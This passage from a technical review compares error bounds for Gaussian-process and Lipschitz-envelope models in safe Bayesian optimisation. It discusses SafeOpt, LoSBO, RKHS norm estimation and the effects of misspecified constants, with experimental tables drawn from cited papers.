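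Teutsch and colleagues compared the total area covered by each of these bounds on data with chi-squared noise, which is skewed and sub-exponential. The sub-exponential bound covered less than a tenth of the area of their own truncation bound and less than a hundredth of the area of an older one that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2019. The bound that uses only the variance grew rapidly as data accumulated. Knowing the type of noise therefore reduced the area far more than any refinement of the method for unknown noise.

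### The size of the bounds with up to 1,000 measurements

In their main experiment, Teutsch and colleagues measured how the uniform bounds for bounded noise shrink as data accumulate. They used a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale as the worked example, B = 5 and δ = 0.001. The region was an interval of length 10, or the corresponding square or cube. They limited the noise to 0.01, 0.1 or 1, set its standard deviation to one fifth of that limit, and set λ to the square of the limit. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 inputs at random and integrated each bound over the region.

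The split bound was smaller than the thesis bound in every setting. Its relative advantage grew from one to three input dimensions, even though only the split bound uses a grid, which needs many more points in higher dimensions. The advantage grew because 1,000 observations leave most of a three-dimensional region unexplored, and there the thesis bound multiplies a large σ(x) by the noise factor. Shorter length scales increased the advantage for the same reason. With a linear kernel, which allows only straight-line functions, the two bounds were about equal.

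With few measurements, the second bound of Fiedler and colleagues was sometimes the smallest, by up to 7.5% on average. In one dimension with noise of at most 0.1, its multiplier of R‖**w**‖ is about 7.5 after 10 measurements, compared with 8.0 for the split bound. After 1,000 measurements, the multipliers are about 37 and 9. The version of the split bound that uses the noise's standard deviation was even tighter in one dimension with plenty of data, because many measurements then share the weight at each input.

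Correcting for small λ would raise the split bound's multiplier in the one-dimensional runs by at most about 4%. Teutsch and colleagues also print the thesis bound with the doubled logarithm, so if their code does the same, the comparison overstates that bound. The ranking would probably stay the same with both corrected. For 1,000 points in one dimension and noise of at most 0.1, a rough calculation puts the thesis bound at about 17σ(x) with the correct formula and about 22σ(x) with the doubled logarithm. The split bound is at most about 10.5σ(x).

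## Bounds from a Lipschitz constant or another property of the system

The bounds so far for a fixed function f depend on B, an upper limit on its RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical value for B from ordinary engineering knowledge in realistic cases. Engineers more often know a limit on how quickly a response can change. That limit also bounds the error, without a kernel or a probability distribution.

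### Cones and envelopes

Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement error exceeds E. If a measurement at xᵢ returned yᵢ, then f(xᵢ) lies within E of yᵢ, and f(x) lies within L|x − xᵢ| of f(xᵢ). Therefore

yᵢ − E − L|x − xᵢ| ≤ f(x) ≤ yᵢ + E + L|x − xᵢ|.

When there are two inputs, the right-hand side traces a cone standing on its tip, and the left-hand side traces a cone hanging from its tip. The function has to stay between the two cones of every measurement, so it lies between a lower envelope l(x) and an upper envelope u(x):

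l(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − E − L|x − xᵢ|)

u(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + E + L|x − xᵢ|).

In the worked example, exact measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 both returned 0, so f(1) lies between −L and L. Suppose they had returned 0 and 4, with L = 3. The upper envelope at x = 1 is the smaller of 0 + 3 and 4 + 3, and the lower envelope is the larger of 0 − 3 and 4 − 3, so f(1) lies between 1 and 3. With L = 2, the interval shrinks to the single value 2, because only a straight line can rise by 4 over a distance of 2 without exceeding that slope. With L = 1.9, the lower envelope is above the upper one, so no function with that Lipschitz constant fits the data.

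The envelopes hold at all inputs at once, and with certainty if L and E are correct. They also bound the error of any prediction μ(x), whether it comes from a Gaussian process or another model:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ the larger of u(x) − μ(x) and μ(x) − l(x).

A prediction outside the envelopes is certainly wrong, and moving it to the nearer envelope always reduces the error.

### Why no tighter bound exists

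Milanese and Novara (2004) developed this approach for control in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*. They treat a system's next output as an unknown function of its recent inputs and outputs, and consider every function that agrees with the slope limit, the noise limit and the data. They prove that the envelopes are the tightest bounds this information allows.

The reason is that each envelope could itself be the true function. As a minimum of functions that change by at most L per unit of distance, u also changes by at most L. If the data do not contradict L and E, it also passes within E of every observation. The same is true of l, so a narrower interval would exclude a possible value of f(x). (Milanese and Novara assume that f has a continuous slope, whereas the envelopes have kinks, but permitted functions come arbitrarily close to them.)

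They also prove that the midpoint of the envelopes has the smallest worst-case error of any prediction. Its error is at most half the gap between the envelopes, and any other prediction is more than half the gap from one of them. With the observations 0 and 4 and L = 3, the midpoint at x = 1 is 2, and its error is at most 1.

The method takes little computation because it needs one distance per measurement and no matrix inverse. Calliess (2017) argues in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* that even a simple microcontroller could run it.

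Calliess works with a more general assumption, Hölder continuity, which requires that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L|x − x'|^α

for some exponent α between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller α admits functions with infinitely steep points. The square root of x, for instance, has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, but it satisfies the Hölder condition with α = 1/2 and L = 1. The envelopes keep the same form, with L|x − xᵢ|^α in place of L|x − xᵢ|.

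Calliess also adds known limits on the range of f. If f cannot be negative, the lower envelope is never below zero. In the worked example with L = 2, this halves the interval at x = 1 from [−2, 2] to [0, 2].

### The error of a neural network or any other model

We can also draw the cones around the modelling error e(x) = f(x) − μ(x). If μ changes by at most L_μ per unit of distance, then e changes by at most L + L_μ. At a measured input, the residual yᵢ − μ(xᵢ) gives the error to within E. So for every measurement,

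|e(x)| ≤ |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)| + E + (L + L_μ)|x − xᵢ|.

This bound works for a neural network as well as for a Gaussian process. It is never tighter than the envelopes for f, because it replaces the actual prediction μ(x) with the worst value that L_μ allows. The residual becomes useful when the engineer has a separate, smaller limit Lₑ on the slope of f − μ. A good model rises and falls with f, so f − μ can be much flatter than either f or μ.

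Milanese and Novara tried this on a water heater, predicting the temperature from two recent temperatures and two recent voltages. They first assumed slope limits for f. They then subtracted a neural network's prediction and assumed slope limits for the residual that were 38 to 134 times smaller, depending on the input. On 1,000 later measurements, the network alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.80 degrees in simulation. Adding the midpoint of the residual's envelopes reduced the error to 0.70 degrees, while the midpoint of the envelopes for f alone gave 0.96. But Milanese and Novara took the slope limits from fitted networks, not from physics, so the envelopes in this test were estimates and not guaranteed bounds.

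Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the slope of the residual to decide where a robot can trust a learned model. They assume that the true system is free of noise. Let b be the largest distance from any input in a region to the nearest training input, and let e_max be the largest error at a training input. Then the error everywhere in the region is at most

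ε = Lₑb + e_max.

In their one-dimensional illustration, a straight-line model has Lₑ = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e_max = 0.12, so ε = 0.19.

Knuth and colleagues' trusted region is a union of balls of radius r around training inputs where the model is accurate. The robot's next state can differ from the prediction by up to ε, so the planner must aim at least ε inside the region, and r must be larger than ε. In the worst case b = r, so r must satisfy r > Lₑr + e_max. This is possible only if Lₑ is below 1, and then r must exceed e_max/(1 − Lₑ), which is 0.14 for the numbers in the illustration. If Lₑ is 1 or more, increasing r raises the error bound by at least as much. Knuth and colleagues estimate Lₑ from sampled slopes, so their guarantee also depends on that estimate.

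### Comparison with the norm bound

For common kernels, a limit on the RKHS norm implies a limit on the slope. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ dₖ(x, x'), where dₖ(x, x') = √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

The quantity dₖ is a distance between inputs as measured by the kernel. The inequality says that a function's RKHS norm is always a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, which *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) describes as a classic result. In the worked example, inputs a distance r apart have dₖ = √(2 − 2e^(−r²)), which is at most √2 r. A function of norm 5 therefore has a slope of at most 5√2 ≈ 7.07.

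With L = 7.07, the cones give a bound of 7.07 at x = 1, compared with 4.28 from the norm. Part of the difference arises because the cones replace dₖ with a straight line. Cones drawn with dₖ itself give 5.62. The rest arises because the cones use each measurement separately and limit only the differences between values of f, whereas the norm also restricts f in many other ways.

If L = 2 is known, the bound at x = 1 is 2, less than half the norm bound. The tall function of norm 5 is ruled out because its slope reaches about 5.8.

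The comparison changes when measurements are closer together. In the table, the measurements are exact, equally spaced from 0 to 2, and all 0. Each entry is the bound halfway between the first two measurement points.

| Assumption | Spacing 2 | Spacing 1 | Spacing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at most 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Slope at most 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| Second derivative at most 17.3 | 8.66 | 2.17 | 0.54 |
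| Norm at most 5 | 4.28 | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Halving the spacing halves the bound from a slope limit. A limit M on the second derivative gives a bound of Md²/8 between two zeros a distance d apart, so halving the spacing divides it by four. The norm bound falls faster still because, for this kernel, a norm limit restricts derivatives of every order. The m-th derivative is at most ‖f‖√((2m)!/m!), which gives the values 7.07 for m = 1 and 17.3 for m = 2. A good value of L is therefore more useful than the norm limit when data are sparse, and the norm limit is more useful when data are dense, provided that f is that smooth.

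A function can have a Lipschitz constant without a finite norm for the squared-exponential kernel. Functions with corners, such as |x|, are one example. Another is the constant function 1, which has L = 0 and derivatives of every order. For the worked example's kernel, its squared norm would be the sum of (2m)!/(m!² 4ᵐ) over m = 0, 1, 2, …, which diverges. Functions of finite norm can come very close to a constant on any interval, but a theorem that assumes ‖f‖ ≤ B does not cover the constant itself.

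Some kernels do not provide a slope limit at all. Fiedler shows that if the kernel changes by at most L_k per unit of distance, then in general

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖√(2L_k|x − x'|),

which is only a Hölder condition with α = 1/2. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel exp(−|x − x'|) is an example. Its RKHS contains functions that behave like |x|^0.6 near zero, where the slope is infinite. Calliess's form of the envelopes still applies to them.

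### How many measurements a given accuracy needs

If all observations are exact and equal, the gap between the envelopes at x is 2L times the distance from x to the nearest measurement. To guarantee an error of at most η everywhere, even for a flat function, every input must therefore lie within η/L of a measurement.

The table applies this to inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 2 and η = 0.1, which gives a distance of 0.05. The second column is the volume of the region divided by the volume of a ball of radius 0.05, so any arrangement needs at least this many measurements. The third column is the number needed for a regular grid.

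| Number of inputs | Lower limit from volume | Regular grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 128 | 225 |
| 3 | 1,910 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 32,400 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 12.4 million | 244 million |

Halving η multiplies the lower limit by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. Since the envelopes are optimal, no other method, such as a neural network or a Gaussian process, can avoid this growth if its error bound uses only L.

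There are two practical ways around this limit. One, used by Knuth and colleagues, is to keep the robot close to its training data instead of covering the whole space. The other is to use a model whose residual varies slowly. If the residual changes ten times more slowly than f and is negligible at the training inputs, those inputs can be ten times farther apart, and the lower limit on their number falls by a factor of 10ᵈ, or a million for six input dimensions.

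A flat residual is hard to confirm in many dimensions. For a simulated car suspension with 16 inputs, Milanese and Novara built envelopes of a neural network's residual from 7,680 measurements and used them to correct the network. The simulation error fell only from 0.66 to 0.65. They read a negligible correction as confirmation that the network is flexible enough. But in 16 dimensions, most new inputs are probably far from every measurement, and the envelopes there may be too far apart for their midpoint to correct anything.

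### Cones for safety and a Gaussian process for the search

Write h for the safety threshold that f(x) must reach in safe optimisation. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, looks for the maximum of f, starting from a few inputs known to be safe and expanding from there. In the original version, the Gaussian process gives a lower bound μ(x') − βσ(x') at each safe input x', and the algorithm declares another input x safe if

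μ(x') − βσ(x') − L|x − x'| ≥ h.

SafeOpt therefore needs L and a valid β, and a valid β needs a norm limit B.

Fiedler and colleagues remove the second requirement with an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. Each round has three steps:

1. Among the inputs already declared safe, use the Gaussian process to find those that might be the maximum or might help to enlarge the safe set, and choose the one with the widest interval. Call it x'.
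2. Measure f at x' and obtain y.
3. Declare x safe if y − E − L|x − x'| ≥ h.

For example, if h = 0, L = 2, E = 0.1 and the reading is 1.5, every input within 0.7 of x' becomes safe.

The safety proof is short. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. Any input x added later satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(x') − L|x − x'| ≥ y − E − L|x − x'| ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the slope limit, the second follows from the noise limit, and the third is the condition in step 3. So every input the algorithm declares safe is safe, and the algorithm never tries any others.

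The safety proof does not use the Gaussian process, so a wrong kernel, a wrong length scale or a small β can make the search inefficient but not unsafe, and the user may change β during the search. The guarantee is certain, whereas SafeOpt's holds with a stated probability. The safe set consists of the starting inputs and all inputs where the lower envelope is at least h. Since that envelope is optimal, no larger set is certain to be safe under the same assumptions.

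LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee about the search itself. Under certain conditions on the kernel, SafeOpt provably gets close to the best input it can reach safely. Fiedler and colleagues found that the proof does not carry over to LoSBO, because it relies on using the Gaussian process to help decide which inputs are safe. With SafeOpt, repeated measurements at x' bring the lower bound closer to f(x'), and the safe set can grow. LoSBO subtracts the full E from each reading separately. If f(x') is less than 2E above the threshold, an unfavourable reading adds no new inputs, and averaging several readings does not help. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, but did not encounter one in their experiments.

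Those experiments used 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 measurements per run. Each result was scored as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum. LoSBO averaged 91%, and SafeOpt with a valid β and the correct norm averaged 82%. About 30% of the SafeOpt runs never got started, compared with 0.02% for LoSBO. A valid β for a norm of 10 is larger than 10, which makes the intervals so wide that SafeOpt often cannot declare any new input safe. LoSBO could use β = 2 because its safety did not depend on β. Fiedler and colleagues gave both algorithms a value of L only 10% above the true one, which they had computed from the test function. A real user would have a less accurate value, and a larger L makes the safe set grow more slowly.

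SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of candidate inputs, which becomes impractical in more than about three dimensions. Apart from the starting inputs, LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls around the measured inputs, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB can search each ball with ordinary numerical optimisation instead of a grid. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on functions with up to ten dimensions. In one dimension, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid β.

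Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge and detailed simulations as sources for L. They leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the value is reliable.

### Monotonicity, separate slope limits and physical structure

If f never decreases as x increases, an observation at xᵢ limits f from above at every smaller input, with no allowance for distance. The envelopes become

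l(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − E − L max(xᵢ − x, 0))

u(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + E + L max(x − xᵢ, 0)).

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L = 5, and exact observations give f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 4. The Lipschitz constant alone bounds f(1) between −1 and 5. If f is also known to be monotonic, f(1) lies between 0 and 4. Beyond the last measurement, at x > 2, monotonicity keeps the lower bound at 4, while the upper bound still rises with slope L.

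With random noise, monotonicity also lets confidence intervals adapt to unknown smoothness. *Adaptive Inference in Multivariate Nonparametric Regression Models Under Monotonicity* (2020) considers monotone, Hölder continuous functions and intervals that adapt to an unknown constant L with the exponent α fixed. The loss from adapting stays limited however many candidate constants the user considers, as long as they all lie between two fixed positive values. The user still has to supply the largest candidate, and the paper does not give an explicit number for the loss.

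A single L can make the bound needlessly loose when f reacts strongly to one input and weakly to another. Suppose f changes by at most 10 per unit of the first input and at most 0.1 per unit of the second. A single constant has to be about 10, so the bound is about 10 at a point one unit from a measurement along the second input. With separate limits L₁, L₂, …, we can replace L|x − xᵢ| in the envelopes with the sum of each limit times the distance moved in that input, which reduces the bound to 0.1. Milanese and Novara considered separate limits difficult to use directly, so they rescaled the inputs to let a single constant cover all the permitted slopes as tightly as possible. This gives a bound of 0.14 in the same example. For the water heater, rescaling let them treat temperatures and voltages differently.

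Physics may supply the form of part of f, and then only the remainder needs a slope limit. Milanese and Novara simulated a mass on a spring with a damper, where the next position is

1.8 × (current position) − 0.82 × (previous position) + 0.0024 sin(previous position) + 0.047 tanh(3 × force).

The slope of this function reaches about 2.0. Subtracting the fitted linear model leaves a residual whose slope never exceeds 0.082, which makes the allowance for distance 24 times smaller. Correcting the linear model with the midpoint of the residual's envelopes gave a simulation error of 0.091, compared with 0.262 and 0.299 for two neural networks.

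However, the slope limit that Milanese and Novara assumed for the residual was 0.0024, about 34 times too small. Their method accepts any constant consistent with the data, and with a noise limit of 0.08, noise could account for the discrepancies. The predictions were still good, but the envelopes in this example are not guaranteed.

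## What happens when the assumed constant is wrong

If the true norm of f exceeds the assumed B, the norm bounds no longer apply, and this may not be visible in the model's output. Many users never choose a B and instead multiply σ(x) by a fixed number, usually 2. Fiedler and colleagues tested in 2024 how often this fails.

### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2, using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. On average, the function left the band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

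That spread is far larger than the standard deviation of about 45 that noise alone would give if every function had the same 27% chance of failing. The largest possible standard deviation with this average is about 4,450, which would require each function to fail either always or never. Most of the functions must therefore have failed almost every time or hardly at all. The 27% mainly reflects how many functions were difficult, not the risk that fresh noise creates for one particular machine.

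The test's design helps explain this. According to the paper, all the measurements lay between 0 and 1, but the check covered the whole interval. Half of that interval is more than 0.5 from the measured range. The data have almost no influence there, so the band runs from −2 to 2 in every data set. A function that exceeds 2 in that half fails the check all 10,000 times.

The researchers also required the band to contain the function at all points at once, but a band of two standard deviations gives only pointwise coverage. By Rice's formula, roughly half of all draws from the prior would leave the band somewhere in the unmeasured half of the interval, so a correct prior would not have prevented such failures.

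### Unsafe queries in SafeOpt

A band that misses f does harm only if the algorithm relies on it where it misses. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of norm 10, starting from random safe points and using a slope limit 10% above the true one. The algorithm tried an unsafe input in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with a valid β based on the true norm. Wrongly setting the norm to 2.5 led to unsafe inputs in 1,338 runs, although the formula was meant to allow at most 100.

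These are the failure rates for the worst of 100 functions, according to the paper's summary table. The averages over all 100 are much lower. The last column gives the score as a percentage of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum.

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 89% |
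| B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 89% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 77% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, even though the assumed norm is a quarter of the true one. Someone whose machine resembles the worst function can't rely on that average. Setting β = 2 is even less safe, because the valid formula adds a noise term to B, so its β is always above 2.5.

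### Why practitioners fix the multiplier anyway

In a 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the best-known formulas for β were too loose or too hard to compute. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt used a heuristic instead, usually a constant. Published applications have used 2, 3 and 4. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), Capone, Lederer and Hirche also call the theoretical values too conservative to be practical.

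Fixed multipliers have worked on real robots. Fiedler and colleagues accept that they can be useful, but object that someone has to find the right value. Finding it by trial and error means risking the accidents that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent. If a crash only wastes an experiment, they recommend algorithms that allow a few crashes and explore more aggressively.

The determinant formula for β is easy to compute, but it still needs B.

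### Why a very large B is no solution

If an engineer who does not know the norm assumes a huge one, more runs can fail to get started. In the table, doubling B from 10 to 20 more than doubles the share of runs that never do.

Suppose the noise has scale 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. After one measurement at a safe input x', σ(x') is about 0.1, and the determinant formula gives β = 13.7 for B = 10. The lower bound at x' is then 1.37 below the prediction, so SafeOpt cannot classify any neighbour as safe unless the prediction is at least that far above the threshold. For B = 20 the margin is 2.36. Twenty measurements at x' would reduce the two margins to 0.32 and 0.54, but each run in the experiment had only 20 measurements in total.

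In a 2025 example from Tokmak and colleagues, a guess of five times the true norm left no input that the algorithm could classify as safe. Fiedler and colleagues point out that users cannot judge whether a guess is generous, because they have no scale to compare it with.

### Why engineering knowledge does not give a number for B

None of the RKHS norm formulas that Fiedler and colleagues reviewed lets an engineer derive an upper bound on the norm from realistic knowledge of a system. Some use the values of f at finitely many inputs, which nobody knows without measuring f. Others express the norm as a weighted sum of coefficients or a weighted integral over frequencies. These explain what the norm penalises, but an engineer would need to know all the coefficients or the full frequency content accurately.

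The frequency formula shows how hard that is. For a kernel that depends only on x − x', the squared norm is proportional to

∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω,

where f̂ and k̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. For the worked example's kernel, 1/k̂(ω) grows like exp(ω²/4). A long wave of height a and frequency ω therefore contributes about a·exp(ω²/8) to the norm, up to a factor that depends on its length.

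A response with height 1 and frequency 2 has a norm of 1.65 in these units. Adding a ripple with height 0.00001 and frequency 10, whose own norm is 2.68, raises the total to 3.15, nearly twice as large. No ordinary sensor would detect the ripple, and it raises the steepest slope only from 2 to 2.0001. An engineer could therefore know the height and slope of a response almost perfectly and still estimate B badly.

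A known norm is still a standard assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as given, and Teutsch and colleagues (2026) cite many earlier papers that do the same.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

Since data alone give only a lower limit on the norm, a method that estimates an upper limit needs some further assumption. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, base theirs on simulated functions:

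1. Generate many random functions that fit the data to within the noise. Each is a sum of kernels. The data determine the coefficients of the kernels centred on measured inputs, and the computer draws the other centres at random, with coefficients between −a and a.
2. Compute the norm of each function from the double sum.
3. Average the norms and add a margin, because the number of functions is finite.

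If ‖f‖ is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions, the result is an upper limit on ‖f‖ that holds with a stated probability. In an example with a true norm of 1, the limit was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and a is too small.

Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method replaces the average with a high percentile. It assumes that the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution, which need not be known. The calculation uses the scenario approach, a technique from robust control that finds a value that works in many random scenarios and then bounds the chance that it fails in a new one.

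Here each simulated norm is a scenario. From 1,000 norms, the algorithm can discard about the 78 largest and use the largest remaining one as B. If this B were too small for more than 10% of the distribution, we would expect more than 100 of the 1,000 norms to exceed it, and the probability that only 78 do is below 1%. So with 99% confidence, B covers at least 90% of the distribution and therefore has at least a 90% chance of covering the true norm. Combined with an error bound that holds with 99% probability, this gives a safety guarantee of about 89%. A neural network also predicts the norm, but only to keep B from falling too low, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

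In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for 2, while the theory allows about 20. But the researchers built the test functions from randomly placed kernels, much like the simulated ones, so the test provides little evidence of how well the estimate works for functions that arise in other ways.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measurements. This can help because a function is often roughest at unsafe inputs. For example, performance can change abruptly at the edge of stability, because a state multiplied by 0.9999 at each step shrinks towards zero, while one multiplied by 1.0001 grows without limit. A norm for the whole range must include that abrupt change, even if the algorithm never takes measurements near it.

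### Whether the assumption is easier to defend than B

Tokmak and colleagues concede that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution of functions, and that their method is therefore essentially Bayesian. They reply that fixing B in advance also restricts f, and that their estimate can adjust as data arrive. This is an advantage, because a bad guess for a fixed B stays in place for the whole search.

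However, the early estimates depend heavily on settings the user chooses. Before any data arrive, a random function with N kernels has a typical norm of a√(N/3). With a = 1, this is 5.8 for the 100 kernels in the 2024 example and 12.9 for the 500 that the 2025 experiments typically used. The limit of 5.71 after five measurements therefore came mostly from the settings. Doubling a would roughly double the limit, and engineers have no more basis for choosing a than for choosing B.

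One of the 2024 experiments deliberately set a to 0.04 for a function of norm 2, which gives a typical norm of 0.23 before any data are observed. The algorithm remained safe, but SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not. The paper notes that when a is this small, the algorithm may be relying on its neural network's prediction, and the formal guarantee then means little.

The assumption would be more convincing if the comparison functions came from other machines of the same design instead of a random number generator.

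### Extrapolating the norm from dense, exact data

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates ‖f‖ without simulated functions. With exact data, ‖μ‖ rises towards ‖f‖ as the measurements become denser. The paper proves that the gap shrinks at least as fast as a power of the spacing h if f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires. Its first algorithm computes ‖μ‖² for several spacings, fits the curve c − c'hᵇ and takes √c as the estimate of ‖f‖. A second algorithm extrapolates the increases in ‖μ‖ from one spacing to the next and is meant to give an upper limit on ‖f‖.

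The table shows their results for sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, with up to 513 measurements.

| Matérn kernel, smoothness | True norm | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| 3/2 | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 |
| 5/2 | 64.68946 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 |

The estimates are very accurate. According to the paper, the second algorithm always gave an upper limit, but its value in the first row is slightly too low. The same function has a norm of 4.5 or 65 depending on the kernel, so experience with one kernel does not help in guessing B for another.

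The method needs exact measurements on a dense grid, which limits it to a few input dimensions, and it does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that it is still partly heuristic with finitely many points, because the proven rate describes the limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. An engineer exploring an unfamiliar machine could not safely collect the data it needs, but the method suits problems where f is itself a computation. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a controller for a simulated chemical reactor, where each value of f is the solution of an optimisation problem that takes too long to solve in real time. With the estimated norm of 46, the error bound for a fast approximation held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid.

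### Estimating a Lipschitz constant

LoSBO avoids B by using only L and a noise limit for safety. Tokmak and colleagues object that both are usually unknown and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The main methods start from observed slopes:

- Strongin's rule, from 1973, multiplies the steepest slope between measurements by a safety factor.
- Wood and Zhang (1996) record the steepest slope in each of many random batches, fit a distribution with an upper end to these values, and take that end as the estimate.
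- Calliess subtracts an allowance for noise from each difference before computing the slope, and updates the estimate as data arrive.
- Milanese and Novara take slopes from a fitted model.

None of these gives a guaranteed upper limit without further assumptions. In the worked example, the steepest observed slope is zero, so multiplying it by any safety factor still gives zero.

Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimation is unsuitable when every trial must be safe, because the measurements used for the estimate would also have to be safe. They argue for choosing L from physical knowledge, which nobody knows how to turn into a value for B. So the objection is fair where L has to come from data, but L still has an advantage over B where physical knowledge can supply it.

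A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B. The earlier LoSBO example assumed L = 2, so every input within 0.7 of the measurement counted as safe. If f can actually change by 3 per unit of distance, it could fall below the threshold 0.47 from the measurement.

### A kernel with the wrong length scale

The norm depends on the kernel, so a wrong length scale can invalidate a B that was otherwise correct. For squared-exponential kernels, the RKHS for a long length scale lies inside the RKHS for a shorter one.

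If the assumed length scale is too short, f is still in the space. In one dimension, its norm grows by a factor of at most the square root of the ratio of the true length scale to the assumed one, so assuming half the true length scale multiplies the norm by at most 1.41.

The other direction is much worse. Take a single kernel function with the true length scale, which has norm 1. If the assumed length scale is r times the true one, its norm becomes

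1/√(r√(2 − r²)).

The norm is 1.06 when the assumed length scale is 20% too long and 1.89 when it is 40% too long. At r = √2 (about 41% too long) and above, the norm is infinite, so no finite B can bound it.

A wrong length scale matters less with Matérn kernels, because changing it changes the norm only by a limited factor. For smoothness 3/2, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8, turning a norm of 10 into 80. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a Matérn length scale four times too long and reported unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, since the worst rate cannot be below the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%. A length scale one fifth of the true value mainly made the search less effective.

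Fiedler and colleagues also fitted a squared-exponential kernel, with the correct length scale, to functions from a Matérn RKHS. The search performed about as well as with the right kernel, even though such functions generally have no finite norm in the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel family.

### Bounds for unknown length scales

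Capone and colleagues treat the length scale as random too. The user specifies a prior distribution for it, and the data turn this into a posterior. Instead of the single best value, the method uses an interval from ℓ₁ to ℓ₂ that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. For every length scale ℓ in the interval,

σ_ℓ(x) ≤ √(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) σ_ℓ₁(x).

With exact data, this follows from the nested spaces. The standard deviation σ(x) is the largest error at x among functions of norm at most 1, and a function with norm at most 1 for the longer length scale ℓ₂ has norm at most √(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) for the shorter length scale ℓ₁. With several inputs, the factor is the product of these square roots, one per input.

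The resulting uniform bound covers every length scale in the interval, but it is extremely loose. Its multiplier includes the term 2‖**y**‖/s, where s is the noise standard deviation, to account for differences between the predictions for different length scales. With a hundred observations of typical size 1 and s = 0.1, this term is 200. If each of 21 length scales is uncertain by a factor of two, the product of square roots is about 1,450.

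Capone and colleagues therefore did not use this multiplier in their experiments. They kept σ(x) for the short length scales and set β to 2. Their formula multiplies σ(x) by √β, so each band is μ(x) ± 1.41σ(x). The table shows how many held-out observations fell outside the bands. The fully Bayesian method averages predictions over the posterior for the length scales.

| Data | Training points | Short length scales | Standard fit | Fully Bayesian |
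|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |

If the model is right, a band of ±1.41σ should miss about 16% of true function values. The measured rates also include the noise in the observations, which may explain part of the 98%. The short length scales clearly helped, but even with them the bands missed more than a third of the house prices with the larger training set. These experiments do not test the theorem, whose bands would be far wider.

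The result also depends on the prior for the length scale. In the worked example, widening this prior to be cautious makes the band narrower, because the two zeros make long length scales more likely. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 3, the shortest 95% interval starts at about 0.18. If it is uniform from 0 to 10, the interval starts at about 1.33 and excludes the example's actual length scale of 0.71. The standard deviation at x = 1 is then 0.37 instead of 0.857.

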